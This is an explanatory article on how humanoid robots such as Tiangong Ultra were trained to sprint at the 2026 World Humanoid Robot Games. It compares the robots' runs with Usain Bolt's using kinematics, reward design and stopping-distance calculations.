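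A robot without hands cannot pick up a box or open a door with a round knob. One with fewer leg joints has fewer ways to step around an obstacle or recover from a sideways push. X-Humanoid used other robots for most of the practical work at the Games. According to 新京报, it planned to enter Tiangong 3.0 in the emergency-response contest and Tianyi 2.5-TE in the supermarket, restaurant, factory, office and household contests.

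## How the robot was trained to run

Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, told 新京报 that most teams now train their robots to move by "imitation reinforcement learning". Engineers record people running, jumping, dancing or boxing, and a reinforcement learning system uses the recordings as examples. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Tang said the resulting movements can stay close to the human ones or become unlike anything a person does.

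X-Humanoid has described Tiangong Ultra's training only in outline. Guo Yijie, who leads the robot's development, said his team used human motion data to train its robots for the obstacle race (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). UBTech's *Gait Training and Deployment Guide* summarises the training code that X-Humanoid has published for its Tiangong robots.

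The finer details have to come from research on similar robots. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match, a robot trained at the robot maker Noetix Robotics and Tsinghua University. Like Ultra, it is 1.8 metres tall. It ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, which is much slower than Ultra but fast enough to run into many of the same problems.

### Copying a human runner

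Training starts with motion capture, which tracks how a person's joints move. A robot's limb lengths and joint ranges differ from a person's, so software converts each human pose into joint angles the robot can reach. Huang and colleagues needed only 268 seconds of converted movement, covering standing, turning on the spot, walking and running.

Ultra can exceed 17 metres per second, faster than any human has ever run, so these examples cannot include a person running at that speed. *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a milder version of this problem. It describes five recorded sequences as repeating cycles and uses the cycles to generate joint movements for speeds above those in the recordings. With this guidance, a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, reached 6 metres per second. X-Humanoid may extend its recordings to higher speeds in a similar way, or let the robot depart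 from them when it runs fast. Tang's comment about movements that no person makes suggests the second.

The robot then practises in a physics simulation, where thousands of copies can train at once and falls cause no damage. Huang and colleagues simulated 32,768 copies on eight graphics cards and finished in about 15 hours. Researchers have trained X-Humanoid's robots with 4,096 copies on just one card. *LiPS* (2025) used this setup for a 1.63-metre Tiangong, and *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) used it for the larger Tiangong 2.0 Pro.

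### One pass through the control loop

Each simulated robot repeats the same short loop, and the real robot later does the same. Four terms describe it:

- The state is the robot's situation at one moment, including its joint angles, joint speeds, tilt and contact with the ground.
- The action is the next command, usually a target angle for each joint.
- The policy is the program that turns information about the state into an action.
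- The reward is a number that scores the result. The loop needs it only during training.

Huang and colleagues' policy is a neural network with about 470,000 adjustable numbers. Fifty times a second, it receives the commanded speed and turn rate, the body's tilt and rotation, the angle and speed of all 17 joints, and its own previous action. It gets no direct measurement of the robot's forward speed. It uses the ten latest sets of readings, which cover 0.2 seconds, because foot impacts shake the body so much that a single set can be unreliable.

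The policy doesn't set the motors' torque itself. For each joint, a simpler controller does this with a short formula:

torque = kp × (target angle − angle) − kd × joint speed

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and kp sets the spring's stiffness. The second works like a damper that resists fast movement, and kd sets its strength.

Suppose a knee is at 0.50 radians (about 29 degrees) and turning at 4 radians per second, and the policy sets a target of 0.80 radians. With an illustrative kp of 300 and kd of 5, the controller commands a torque of 300 × 0.30 − 5 × 4, or 70 N·m. In the Tiangong 2.0 Pro experiments, the policy ran 100 times a second and the joint controllers ran 500 times a second, so each controller calculated the torque five times per target. After two milliseconds, the knee has moved to about 0.508 radians. If it has sped up to 5 radians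 per second, the torque drops to 300 × 0.292 − 5 × 5, or about 63 N·m. Ten milliseconds after setting the first target, the policy receives new readings and sets a new target for every joint.

If a policy outputs a set of targets 100 times a second, a robot running at 17 metres per second covers 17 centimetres between sets. X-Humanoid has not said how often Ultra's policy runs.

Its robots probably use the same kind of joint controller, though. Tang told 新京报 that each type of robot body has its own controller because engineers must fine-tune stiffness and damping for each type.

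### What the reward encourages

During training, the algorithm scores every pass through the loop. Huang and colleagues used this formula:

reward = 0.8 × (task + penalties) + 0.2 × style

The task score rises as the robot gets closer to the commanded speed and direction. Penalties subtract points for wasting energy, changing commands abruptly or pushing a joint towards its limits. For the style score, the researchers used a technique called adversarial motion priors, training further neural networks to distinguish the robot's movements from the human recordings. The more human the networks rate a movement, the higher its score. X-Humanoid's published code uses a similar style reward, according to UBTech, and adds one for keeping a regular running rhythm.

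The robot learns to balance partly without a separate reward for it. In the usual set-up, a fall ends the attempt, and the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. This works only if staying upright earns more reward than falling. Huang and colleagues had to rule out negative style scores because the policy otherwise learned to end its attempts early to avoid them.

The weights in the formula affect how human the robot looks. Suppose a human-like stride scores 0.9 for the task, −0.1 in penalties and 0.5 for style. With a weight of 0.8 on the task and penalties combined and 0.2 on style, its total is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.74. A stranger but faster stride scores 1.0 for the task, the same penalties and only 0.2 for style. Its total is 0.76, so training will favour it. If the two parts had equal weight, the human-like stride would score higher, by 0.65 to 0.55.

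The algorithm then changes the policy slightly so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. Huang and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds of this.

They also found that rewarding a robot for turning at the commanded rate, as engineers usually do, can fail at high speed. A sprinting robot's torso twists left and right with every stride, so its turn rate at any moment is a poor indicator of where it is going. In simulation at 6.5 metres per second, a policy trained with this reward ran a circle with a radius of 147 metres when the commanded radius was 19 metres. Rewarding the direction of travel instead reduced the radius to 24 metres.

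### From simulation to a real robot

No simulation matches a real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulated physics during training, including ground friction and the robot's mass, centre of gravity and motor behaviour. A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, which should fall within that range.

Huang and colleagues put their policy on the robot without further training, and so did the researchers who worked with Tiangong 2.0 Pro. Before putting a policy on a robot, engineers can test it in a second simulator, which X-Humanoid's code supports. A policy that depends on an error in one simulator will probably fail in the other.

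The margin for error shrinks as a robot nears its top speed. At the highest speed Huang and colleagues tested on hardware, their robot's hips and knees used about 99 per cent of their maximum torque. In simulation, the robot recovered from every push at 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 56 per cent of backward pushes and 72 per cent of sideways ones.

When Huang and colleagues relaxed the torque limits in simulation, their robot could run faster, so its motors limited its speed more than its training did. Better training alone could not have got it anywhere near 8.64 seconds, which supports Guo's view that stronger joints were Ultra's key upgrade.

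### Ultra's three programs

X-Humanoid brought three policies to the Games, and the two faster ones were less proven. This trade-off is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results, because a faster policy leaves less torque for correcting mistakes. That may also be why the policy the team tried on the morning of the final failed on the competition track after working in trials. A small difference in the surface could have been enough to make it fail, though Baptista gives no cause.

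Guo told 新京报 that his team had adapted its algorithms to high-speed running, then tuned them separately for acceleration in the 100 metres and for bends in the 400 and 1,500. The engineers trained the robot to accelerate harder and follow its speed command more closely to shorten the start, according to the motion-control specialist Han Gang in 新京报.

Varying the physics in training should prepare a policy for differences between individual robots, but only up to a point, and a policy that has to tolerate a very wide range of conditions will often be slower. A single robot can also change as it runs. Han told 刘 (2026) in *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录* that hot joints can disrupt learned movements, so a robot that takes a bend well on the first lap may not manage it on the fourth. This matters less over 100 metres, but the team was testing its sprinters hard between races.

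The engineers tuned the navigation program separately from the running policy. The running policy keeps the robot upright and moving, while the navigation program determines the robot's position and where it should go. Han said the robots carried a scanner on their heads, almost certainly lidar, which measures distances with laser light. By comparing the scanner's readings with a 3D map of the hall, the robots could locate themselves to within centimetres and follow a planned path down the lane.

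The navigation program then has to pass its corrections to the running policy. In training, Huang and colleagues set the commanded turn rate to half the heading error per second, so an error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) produced a command to turn at 0.05 radians per second. X-Humanoid has not described how it links the two programs, but it must have something that does the same job.

A robot that runs at 12 metres per second and points one degree off course drifts sideways by about 21 centimetres every second, so from the middle of a standard 1.22-metre lane it would reach the line in about three seconds. If it corrects its course too strongly, it will weave from side to side. Each running policy may respond a little differently to the same correction, which is presumably why the engineers adjusted both navigation and running controls between races.

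### Omni's "shy" run

Training also produced the most talked-about running style of the Games. On 23 August Tiangong Omni won the small-group 400 metres with its body pitched far forward and its arms up near its face. Users of the Chinese social network Weibo nicknamed it the "shy robot", according to Zhuang, in *A Chinese Robot Beat Usain Bolt’s 100-Meter Record. Should We Be Impressed?*

Tang said nobody had designed the pose. The engineers wanted speed and gold medals, and many rounds of training produced a gait with less arm movement and more waist rotation, which made Omni faster. He didn't explain why this worked. One likely reason is that Omni's waist motor can cancel the twist that each leg swing gives the body, as human sprinters do with their arms. Using the waist also keeps Omni's shoulder joints from overheating.

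Han put more emphasis on the lean. He told Liu that Omni had a strong waist and legs, and that lowering its centre of gravity let it take longer steps while still stepping quickly. He told The Beijing News that from the side it looked like a dinosaur, with its body and hands stretched forward and its knees very close to the ground.

Omni also learned in simulation to stay low through bends. Tang told Yicai that a badly controlled robot can fly off the track when it turns, and that his team had spent a lot of time on this problem. Huang and colleagues' robot similarly learned to lean more than 25 degrees into fast turns, although no part of its reward was for leaning.

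The effect of the shy pose is hard to judge because X-Humanoid has released no comparison of Omni running with and without it, and the robot's hardware was changing at the same time. Han told 新京报 that Omni had been much slower a month before the Games, and that the team had since made it lighter, more powerful and better cooled.

Huang and colleagues' robot also lowered its centre of gravity as it exceeded the speeds in its human recordings, but it swung its arms more rather than less. A low posture may therefore suit many sprinting robots, while the best use of the arms probably depends on how strong the waist and shoulders are.

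### Cassie's record of 2022

Cassie, an American robot that is essentially a pair of legs with five motors in each, learned to run without recordings of humans. In 2022, a team at Oregon State University used it to set the Guinness World Record for the fastest 100 metres by a two-legged robot, with a time of 24.73 seconds. *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (Crowley, Dao and colleagues, 2025) explains the team's method.

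The researchers rewarded Cassie for keeping a rhythm. A clock signal set when each foot should be on the ground or in the air, and the robot received a reward when, for example, a foot that should have been planted stayed still. The stride frequency and the share of time each foot spent in the air defined the rhythm. Earlier work had fixed these two settings or tuned them by hand.

Crowley and colleagues instead trained one policy on a wide range of settings, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. They then searched in simulation for the best combination of settings at each speed, scoring each combination on how closely Cassie held the commanded speed, how much energy it used per metre, and how much torque and motor speed it needed. Any combination that made Cassie fall scored zero.

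They had expected high speeds to require quick steps, but the search favoured longer, less frequent ones, with more time off the ground. At a high stride frequency, each foot touches the ground so briefly that it has to push harder to keep the same speed.

The record rules also required Cassie to start from a standstill, finish standing and not fall. The running policy could only step on the spot when told to stop, so the team added a second policy for standing. To start, the controller switched to the running policy and set its clock to a point in the stride when both feet press down about equally, because that is the part of the stride closest to standing.

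Stopping was harder. When the controller switched to the standing policy as soon as the operator gave the signal, fewer than 10 per cent of attempts succeeded, because Cassie tipped over. The team then made the controller wait until one foot was at its highest point, so that Cassie could put that foot down where it would best absorb the remaining momentum. This raised the success rate to about two in three. Cassie also tended to creep forward under the running policy when the commanded speed was zero, so the team set a slightly negative speed instead. After that, Cassie had no failed stops in more than 20 trials.

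Cassie ran three successful timed trials on 11 May 2022, after two early falls that the team attributed to operator error. Crowley and colleagues list the best time as 24.37 seconds, but the Guinness record is 24.73 seconds. Someone probably swapped two digits, and the official figure is safer to use.

The simulated robot could also run at 5 metres per second and finish in about 22 seconds, but the real one could not hold that speed. At the 4 metres per second the team used on the track, simulated times were all close to 24.4 seconds, while real times ranged up to 27.38. A human operator helped steer Cassie, including on the 2022 record run, and the researchers blamed most of the spread in real times on the operator's errors.

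### Who steered in the 100 metres

Almost certainly nobody steered Tiangong Ultra in 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) and the official English preview both contain the same ambiguous exemption for "hurdles", but 刘 reports that the two exempt events were obstacle races and that the robots in all the others ran by themselves after a single start command.

The organisers' first announcement was less clear. In June, Xinhua listed the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay among the races that would become fully autonomous, but did not mention the flat 100. The same report helps to explain why the obstacle races were exempt. The organisers stopped adjusting results in those races according to how a team controlled its robot, because they wanted to test whether the machines could get through rough ground at all. That reason for allowing remote control does not apply to a flat sprint.

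X-Humanoid's own account supports the other evidence that nobody steered Ultra in 2025 either. Tang said the company had always favoured full autonomy, and that its robots were semi-autonomous in the first half marathon and fully autonomous in the athletics at the first Games. He said only that most events at the second Games were fully autonomous. Xu Zhiyuan, one of the company's engineers, said in a Chinese newspaper report from August 2025 that Ultra was the only runner at the first Games to navigate entirely by itself. "Only" may be an exaggeration, since 新京报 refers to several autonomous robots that year.

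Baptista writes that the policies let Ultra sprint "without an operator directing every step". This is true, but it doesn't show whether Ultra was remote-controlled. An operator with a controller sends only a speed and a direction, and the policy still works out every step.

Steering by hand would also have been very difficult. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react, and in that time a robot running at 12 metres per second travels 3 metres. Chen Bin, who managed the athletics events, said operators could no longer keep up with the robots on foot.

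The evidence comes almost entirely from the organisers and the company. Chen said officials used an intercom to tell operators when to stop their robots by remote control after the finish. Each team therefore had a radio link to its robot during the race, which could in principle have carried steering commands too, but there is no sign that X-Humanoid used it that way.

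## The run compared with Bolt's, from start to stop

Bolt's 2009 race is one of the best-measured sprints. Lasers behind the start line tracked his position 100 times a second, and *Multicomponent Velocity Measurement for Linear Sprinting* (Štuhec, Planjšek and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data with newer software. For Tiangong Ultra there are only race videos, official times and a few figures from Guo, so most of the robot's numbers below are estimates.

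Bolt also had a tailwind of 0.9 metres per second, while the robots ran indoors. Hernández Gómez, Marquina and Gómez (2013) estimate in *On the performance of Usain Bolt in the 100 metre sprint* that he would have run 9.68 seconds in still air. They call the method crude, but their estimate would increase the robot's margin from 0.94 seconds to 1.04.

### The start

Bolt left the starting blocks 0.146 seconds after the gun. Blocks let a sprinter lean far forward and push almost straight back. In Hernández Gómez and colleagues' model of the race, he initially accelerated at 9.5 metres per second squared (m/s²), close to the acceleration of a falling object.

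Tiangong Ultra started upright. X-Humanoid probably had no choice, since the 2025 rule book required a standing start. A runner who pushes hard from an upright position tips over backwards, because the feet shoot forward from under the body. To match Bolt's initial acceleration, a runner has to lean forward about 44 degrees.

Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist at Brigham Young University who works with USA Track and Field, told AsiaOne that Bolt would have reached five metres almost two seconds before the robot. In the model of Bolt's race, he passed that mark about 1.3 seconds after the gun, so by Hunter's estimate Tiangong Ultra got there at about 3.2 seconds. The robot's long wait in the opening heat accounts for roughly 0.8 seconds of the gap, and its slower acceleration accounts for the rest. Hunter thought robots could get "a lot faster" with starting blocks.

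### Acceleration and top speed

According to Baptista, Tiangong Ultra accelerated slowly up to about 10 metres per second but could exceed 17. Bolt's top speed was 12.32 metres per second. A simple two-phase model can show whether a speed of 17 metres per second is consistent with a time of 8.64 seconds.

Suppose the robot waits 0.5 seconds, accelerates steadily to 17 metres per second and holds that speed to the line:

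1. It has 8.64 − 0.5 = 8.14 seconds in which to cover 100 metres.
2. At 17 metres per second for all of that time, it would cover 138.4 metres, or 38.4 too many.
3. While it accelerates, its average speed is only 8.5 metres per second, so each second of acceleration costs it 8.5 metres.
4. It can therefore spend 38.4 ÷ 8.5, or about 4.5 seconds, accelerating. That takes an acceleration of 17 ÷ 4.5, or about 3.8 m/s².

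This acceleration is well under half of Bolt's initial acceleration, so the reported top speed is plausible. The calculation gives only an estimate of the robot's speed, because it assumes a half-second wait and steady acceleration, and real acceleration varies.

The table compares the modelled run with Bolt's times from *A Kinematics Analysis Of Three Best 100 M Performances Ever* (Maćkała and Mero, 2013). All times are measured from the starting gun.

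| Distance | Bolt, measured | Tiangong Ultra, modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.88 s | 3.76 s |
| 40 m | 4.63 s | 5.11 s |
| 60 m | 6.29 s | 6.29 s |
| 80 m | 7.92 s | 7.46 s |
| 100 m | 9.58 s | 8.64 s |

In this model, the robot is 0.88 seconds behind Bolt at 20 metres, draws level at 60 and wins by about 11 metres. If the modelled robot matched Bolt over the first 20 metres and then accelerated as before, it would finish in about 7.9 seconds.

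Lightning's figures provide a rough check. *100m in 9.32 secs* (the5krunner, 2026) reports a peak of 14.5 metres per second in testing. Assuming the same half-second wait, Lightning would also need to accelerate at about 3.8 m/s² to finish in 9.32 seconds with that top speed. The close match is partly luck, and Lightning may have reached its peak speed in a different run, but the reported speeds and times for both robots are at least consistent.

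The model makes a very slow start unlikely, though. If Tiangong Ultra had accelerated at only 3 m/s² until it reached 10 m/s, it would have had 4.8 seconds left to cover more than 83 metres. Even if it had then jumped instantly to 17 m/s, it would not have covered that distance in time. Either the robot ran well above 17 m/s in the final, or its early acceleration was slow only by comparison with Lightning's.

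Hunter's estimate has the same problem. A robot that took 3.2 seconds to reach five metres would have had to cover the other 95 in 6.2 seconds to finish the opening heat in 9.39. With a top speed of 17 metres per second, it would have had to accelerate at nearly 8 m/s² after the first five metres. A lead of about 1.4 seconds for Bolt at five metres fits the finishing time better.

The robot also needs its power later in the race than Bolt did. Power is force multiplied by speed, so the same push takes more power as a runner speeds up. Accelerating 75 kilograms at 3.8 m/s² takes a force of about 285 newtons, which requires 4.8 kilowatts at 17 metres per second. In Hernández Gómez and colleagues' model, the power accelerating Bolt peaked at 2.6 kilowatts after 0.89 seconds, when he was at about half his top speed.

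If the robot's body meets as much air resistance as Bolt's would at the same speed, the drag at 17 metres per second is about 175 newtons, nearly twice what Bolt faced at his own top speed. The robot then needs about 3 kilowatts just to overcome drag.

### Shorter and faster steps

Bolt took 41 steps, averaging 2.44 metres. AsiaOne reports, based on a review of the race video, that Tiangong Ultra appeared to take more than 50 in the opening heat, which makes its average step less than 2 metres.

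A fair comparison of step rates excludes the time each runner stood still. Bolt was moving for about 9.43 seconds, so he took about 4.3 steps per second. The robot was moving for about 8.4 seconds, so it took about 6 steps per second, or slightly more if it took well over 50 steps.

Bolt is an unusual comparison, however, because he is 1.96 metres tall and takes very long steps even for a sprinter. The other finalists in Berlin averaged 1.77 metres in height, close to the robot's 1.8, and took about 45 steps of 2.23 metres each. Tiangong Ultra's steps were still shorter and faster than theirs, but the gap in length was about half the gap with Bolt.

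Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, told AsiaOne that small steps could help robots keep their balance. "If the stride becomes too wide, they will fall," she said. The search for Cassie's best running rhythm had instead pointed to longer steps at high speed, but Cassie ran at less than a third of Tiangong Ultra's top speed.

The averages also reveal little about the robot's steps at full speed. At 17 metres per second, a robot taking 6 steps per second covers 2.8 metres with each step, about the same as Bolt's step length over his last 20 metres. With 2-metre steps, it would need to take 8.5 per second. Tiangong Ultra may therefore have taken many short steps while accelerating and then run with steps as long as Bolt's. Counting its steps over each part of the track would show whether it did.

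### The last 20 metres

Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert at the University of Montana, told AsiaOne that even world-class sprinters tire and slow in the final 20 metres. A robot does not tire in this way, he said, so it can hold its pace. In the video of the opening heat, Tiangong Ultra appeared to hold its highest speed through the final stage of the race.

This advantage is tiny over 100 metres. According to Maćkała and Mero, Bolt averaged 12.26 metres per second between 60 and 80 metres and 12.05 over the last 20. If he had kept up the higher speed, he would have finished only 0.03 seconds sooner. The other finalists slowed more, from 11.80 to 11.43 metres per second, but that added less than 0.06 seconds to their times.

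Štuhec and colleagues found even less fatigue in Bolt's run. He stayed within 2 per cent of his top speed from about 42 to 94 metres. Tiangong Ultra beat his time because its top speed was much higher, and would have done so even if it had slowed as he did.

### Into the padded wall

Bolt could slow down gradually after the finish, but the robots had only "several metres" between the line and a thick mat, according to SBS News' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Robots were already slamming into the mat on the opening night.

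The final ended the same way. AP reports that several robots, including Tiangong Ultra, crashed into the padded barrier after the finish. Sparks flew, and staff sprayed the machines lying on the ground with fire extinguishers. An AP photograph shows officials putting out a fire on a robot that had hit the barrier. Stretcher crews carried off almost all the runners.

A moving body's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 17 metres per second, a 75-kilogram robot has ½ × 75 × 17², or about 10.8 kilojoules, of kinetic energy. Hernández Gómez and colleagues put Bolt's kinetic energy at about 6.4 kilojoules, using a body mass of 86 kilograms. The robot was lighter than Bolt but had to lose about 70 per cent more energy to stop.

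To stop on its feet, a robot has to push forwards against the track, and the grip of its soles limits how hard it can push. With good grip, it might slow down at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, or 7.85 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so from 17 m/s the robot would need 17² ÷ (2 × 7.85), or about 18 metres. Air resistance would shorten this to about 16 metres.

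The next table shows the same calculation for other speeds, without air resistance. The 2025 speed is based on the robot's actual time of about 26.9 seconds, which the organisers' autonomy bonus reduced to 21.50. The last column gives the average deceleration needed to stop within five metres, a reasonable reading of "several".

| Runner | Speed (m/s) | Distance to stop at 0.8 g | Deceleration to stop in 5 m |
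|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra's actual average in the 2025 final | 3.7 | 0.9 m | 0.1 g |
| Bolt over his last 20 metres | 12.05 | 9 m | 1.5 g |
| Lightning's peak in testing | 14.5 | 13 m | 2.1 g |
| Tiangong Ultra's reported top speed | 17 | 18 m | 3 g |

Stopping was therefore hardly a problem in 2025. In 2026, a robot at full speed would have had to brake at about 3 g, far more than its feet could provide, to stop before a mat five metres past the finish line. If it had braked at 0.8 g from the line, it would still have hit the mat at 14.5 metres per second (52 kilometres per hour). If the mat had then given way by half a metre, the robot would have stopped at an average of about 21 g, which helps explain the damage.

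Even the 18 metres is optimistic, because it assumes the robot starts braking exactly at the line. Chen Bin told 新京报 that robots at these speeds could hardly stop right after the finish even if the operator sent the command immediately. If the operator takes a quarter of a second to react, the robot covers another four metres. The operator could send the command early, but the robot would lose time if it braked before the line.

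### The run-off or the robot?

*人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily (人民網日本語版), discusses why the sprinters always "crash into the wall". One of X-Humanoid's developers told Yicai that the wall was too close for the robots to slow down in time, and that stopping them this way protected the spectators. The developer said the team could get a robot to slow down and stand still in training. Any damaged parts could be repaired or replaced.

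The arithmetic supports the first part of this, since no robot could have stopped on its feet from 17 metres per second in a few metres, however good its software. The claim about training is harder to assess because the developer didn't say what speed the robot can stop from or how much distance it needs. A robot that can stop from 8 metres per second, or from 17 if it has 50 metres to do so, would fit the description.

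Honor's robot, Lightning, may have stopped better on the same track. 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026) reports that it ran the final in 8.83 seconds, 0.19 seconds behind the winner, and stood firmly after finishing. The article is promotional and ends by advertising Honor's next phones, but AP's account is also consistent with one or two robots having stayed on their feet.

If Lightning did stay up, the mat probably helped it stop, since it would have needed about 13 metres to stop by itself from its peak speed in testing. Otherwise, it slowed before the line or the run-off was longer than "several metres" suggests. Hitting the mat and staying up would still count in Honor's favour, because a robot that can take a collision without falling is less likely to break or catch fire.

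X-Humanoid also seems to have accepted the crashes for the sake of speed. Gao Dawei, an engineer with its Tianxiao team, told Xinhua on the evening of the final that the team had chosen a compromise to get the most out of the robot. He presumably meant that it ran at full speed through the line and relied on the mat to stop it. This was a sensible way to win, since the team had spare robots and no further 100-metre race to run.

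Cassie had to finish its 2022 record run standing. Under that rule, Tiangong Ultra's crash would probably have disqualified its 8.64-second run.

Bundle was unimpressed by a sprinter that cannot stop, and told AsiaOne that a good top speed is no use if "all we do is end up in a heap of broken bones". This is a fair criticism of the run as a whole, but it does not establish whether the robot or the track was to blame. A stopping test from full speed with at least 40 metres of clear track would help show which. Tiangong Ultra would need roughly that distance to stop if it could only brake as hard as it accelerates in the two-phase model.

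Guo told Baptista that future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture. Each of these would help in a different way:

- **Less weight** would reduce the energy of a crash. A 60-kilogram robot at 17 metres per second carries about 8.7 kilojoules, a fifth less than a 75-kilogram one. If grip is the limit, however, it needs just as much room to stop, because a lighter robot also presses less hard on the track.
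- **Harder braking** would shorten the distance, but only until the feet start to slip. It also takes strong legs. At 0.8 g, they would have to absorb about 10 kilowatts in the first moments, roughly twice the power that goes into speeding up the robot at the end of its acceleration in the model.
- **A safer posture** would keep the robot from pitching forward over its feet as it brakes. To slow down at 0.8 g with its centre of gravity 0.9 metres above the track, it has to plant its feet about 0.7 metres ahead of its centre of gravity on average. A lower crouch makes this easier, and also means a shorter fall if the robot goes down.

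The robot would have to learn this posture, too, because a policy rewarded for running fast gets little practice at leaning back and planting its feet far ahead. The switch from running to braking also has to come at a suitable point in the stride, as Cassie's developers found. At 17 metres per second and 6 steps per second, delaying the switch by one step adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance.

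A longer run-off would be a simpler fix for the Games. About 25 metres would be enough for the operator to react and the robot to brake to a stop at 0.8 g, while a robot that brakes less hard would need more. The robots could also start braking without the operator's command as they cross the line, since they already track their own position.

### Robots that took bends

Jamkrajang told AsiaOne that better turns and independent decisions would impress her more than more speed. She wanted to see a robot change direction, or notice something in its way and slow down, which she said "we haven't seen" yet.

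In the longer races at the same Games, X-Humanoid's robots held more than 10 metres per second on bends by leaning low, according to Tang's interview with 新京报. On a standard athletics track, the inside bend has a radius of about 36.5 metres. A runner taking it at 10 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 10² ÷ 36.5, or 2.7 m/s² (about 0.28 g), and has to lean inwards by about 16 degrees to stay balanced.

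Running a bend takes more control than running straight, because the robot has to lean by the right amount, hold the lean through the bend and come out of it without falling. But the robot followed a path planned in advance on a stored map, so it did not show the kind of decision Jamkrajang had in mind.

Stopping was also easier for these robots. A robot braking at 0.8 g from 10 metres per second stops in about six metres, and on an oval it can continue around the track if it needs more room.

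The 100-metre robot could not simply have run into the bend at top speed. At 17 metres per second, the same curve requires a sideways acceleration of 0.8 g and a lean of 39 degrees. That would use all the grip assumed in the braking calculation, leaving none for slowing down.

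## The other records and what they can be compared with

X-Humanoid's robots won races at every distance from 100 to 1,500 metres, along with the relay and both jumping finals. The table gives the main results outside the 100 metres. The human marks are men's records unless otherwise noted below, and a dash means reports on the 2026 Games give no figure.

| Event | 2026 winner | Team and robot | 2025 winner | Human mark |
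|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, large group | 38.15 s | Tiangong, with Tiangong Ultra | 1:28.03 | 43.03 s |
| 400 m, small group | 45.66 s | Tiangong, with Tiangong Omni | 1:28.03 | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 2:21.64 | Tianzhuo, with Tiangong Ultra | 6:34.40 | 3:26.00 |
| 4 × 100 m relay | 2:20.79 | Tiangong, probably with Tiangong Ultra | – | 36.84 s |
| 400 m obstacle race | 4:11.44 | Tianjiao, probably with Tiangong Omni | – | none |
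| Standing high jump | 3.40 m | Tianzhuo, with Tiangong Ultra | 0.956 m | 1.6 to 1.9 m |
| Long jump | 7.97 m | Tianjiao, with Tiangong Ultra | 1.25 m, probably from standing | 8.95 m |
| Weightlifting, heavy class | 16 kg | X-Humanoid and a university partner | new event | about 200 kg |

The other 2025 running times are probably unadjusted, unlike the 21.50 seconds in the 100 metres. 刘 reports that a Unitree H1 won the 400 metres that year and that a Unitree subsidiary won the 1,500. Unitree's robots seem to have been remotely controlled, so the autonomy bonus did not apply to them.

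### Which team, which robot

At the Games, a team could run more than one robot model, and several teams could run the same model. X-Humanoid entered four models, according to 新京报, and spread them across several teams. The team Tianzhuo won the 1,500 metres with an Ultra but also took silver in the small-group 100 metres, for which an Ultra is too tall, so it must have had at least two models. Zhuifeng Zaizai and Jinghong Dongli, which came second and third in the large-group 400 metres, both ran Honor's Lightning.

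"Tiangong" is the most confusing name, because it refers to both the whole robot family and one of the teams. Zhang and Chen credit Tianjiao with Omni's "shy" 400-metre win, but Yicai lists the Tiangong team first in that race and Tianjiao fourth. Yicai is almost certainly right, since it gives a time for each of the first four teams.

The medal rankings also depend on the counting method. Among individual teams, Tiangong came first with five golds and four bronzes, according to the technology site 快科技. 深圳新闻网, which relied on material from UBTech, ranks X-Humanoid first overall with 15 golds and 45 medals. But 快科技 credits teams linked to the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot with 18 golds and 46 medals. Many teams were joint ventures with universities, so either total could shift a little under different counting rules.

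### The 400 and 1,500 metres

The first four robots in the large-group 400 metres all beat Wayde van Niekerk's human record of 43.03 seconds. *38.15秒，天工Ultra夺得人形机器人400米赛跑大型组冠军！* (张, 2026) gives 39.45 seconds for second place, 39.66 for third and 40.08 for fourth. According to Live Science, the first three robots in the 1,500 metres beat Hicham El Guerrouj's record of 3:26.00, and second and third both finished in about 2:30.

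These are the fairest comparisons with humans. The robots covered the same distances on foot, from a standing start and around bends. They also ran indoors, without wind.

The robots' advantage grows with distance. Tiangong Ultra's time was about 10 per cent shorter than the human record over 100 metres, 11 per cent shorter over 400 and 31 per cent shorter over 1,500. Nearly all of this increase comes from people slowing down. Van Niekerk averaged 9.3 metres per second over 400 metres and El Guerrouj 7.3 over 1,500, while Tiangong Ultra averaged 10.5 and 10.6.

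That odd result comes from the start, which adds about the same time to both races and so lowers the average speed less in the longer one. If the robot waits half a second and then accelerates at 3.8 m/s², as in the model of its 100-metre run, it must have held about 11.0 metres per second in the 400 and 10.7 in the 1,500, a drop of only 3 per cent.

Human muscles can work at full power for only a few seconds. In a race that lasts minutes, a runner depends heavily on how fast the lungs and blood can deliver oxygen. A motor can draw nearly the same power on the last lap as on the first, as long as the battery has enough charge. If Tiangong Ultra used an average of 5 kilowatts, an illustrative figure, the 1,500 metres would have taken about 200 watt-hours, roughly what two large laptop batteries hold.

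Heat is the more serious limit. Han Gang of X-Humanoid said a team has to compromise on pace to keep the robot's joints from overheating. Several robots failed to finish the 1,500-metre final. Honor's team described the 100 metres as a test of peak power, the 400 as a balance between speed and cooling, and the 1,500 as also a test of pacing, running bends and durability.

The advantage shrinks again over longer distances. Lightning averaged 7.0 metres per second when it won the half marathon in April, beating the human record by 12 per cent. It now has longer legs, so its older hardware may explain some of the smaller advantage, but a robot that runs for 50 minutes also has to shed far more heat and carry far more energy than one that runs for two and a half minutes.

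The 1,500 metres gives the most lopsided result and perhaps the least surprising one, because motor vehicles have outlasted human runners for more than a century. But a machine can now do it on two legs, through several bends, without falling.

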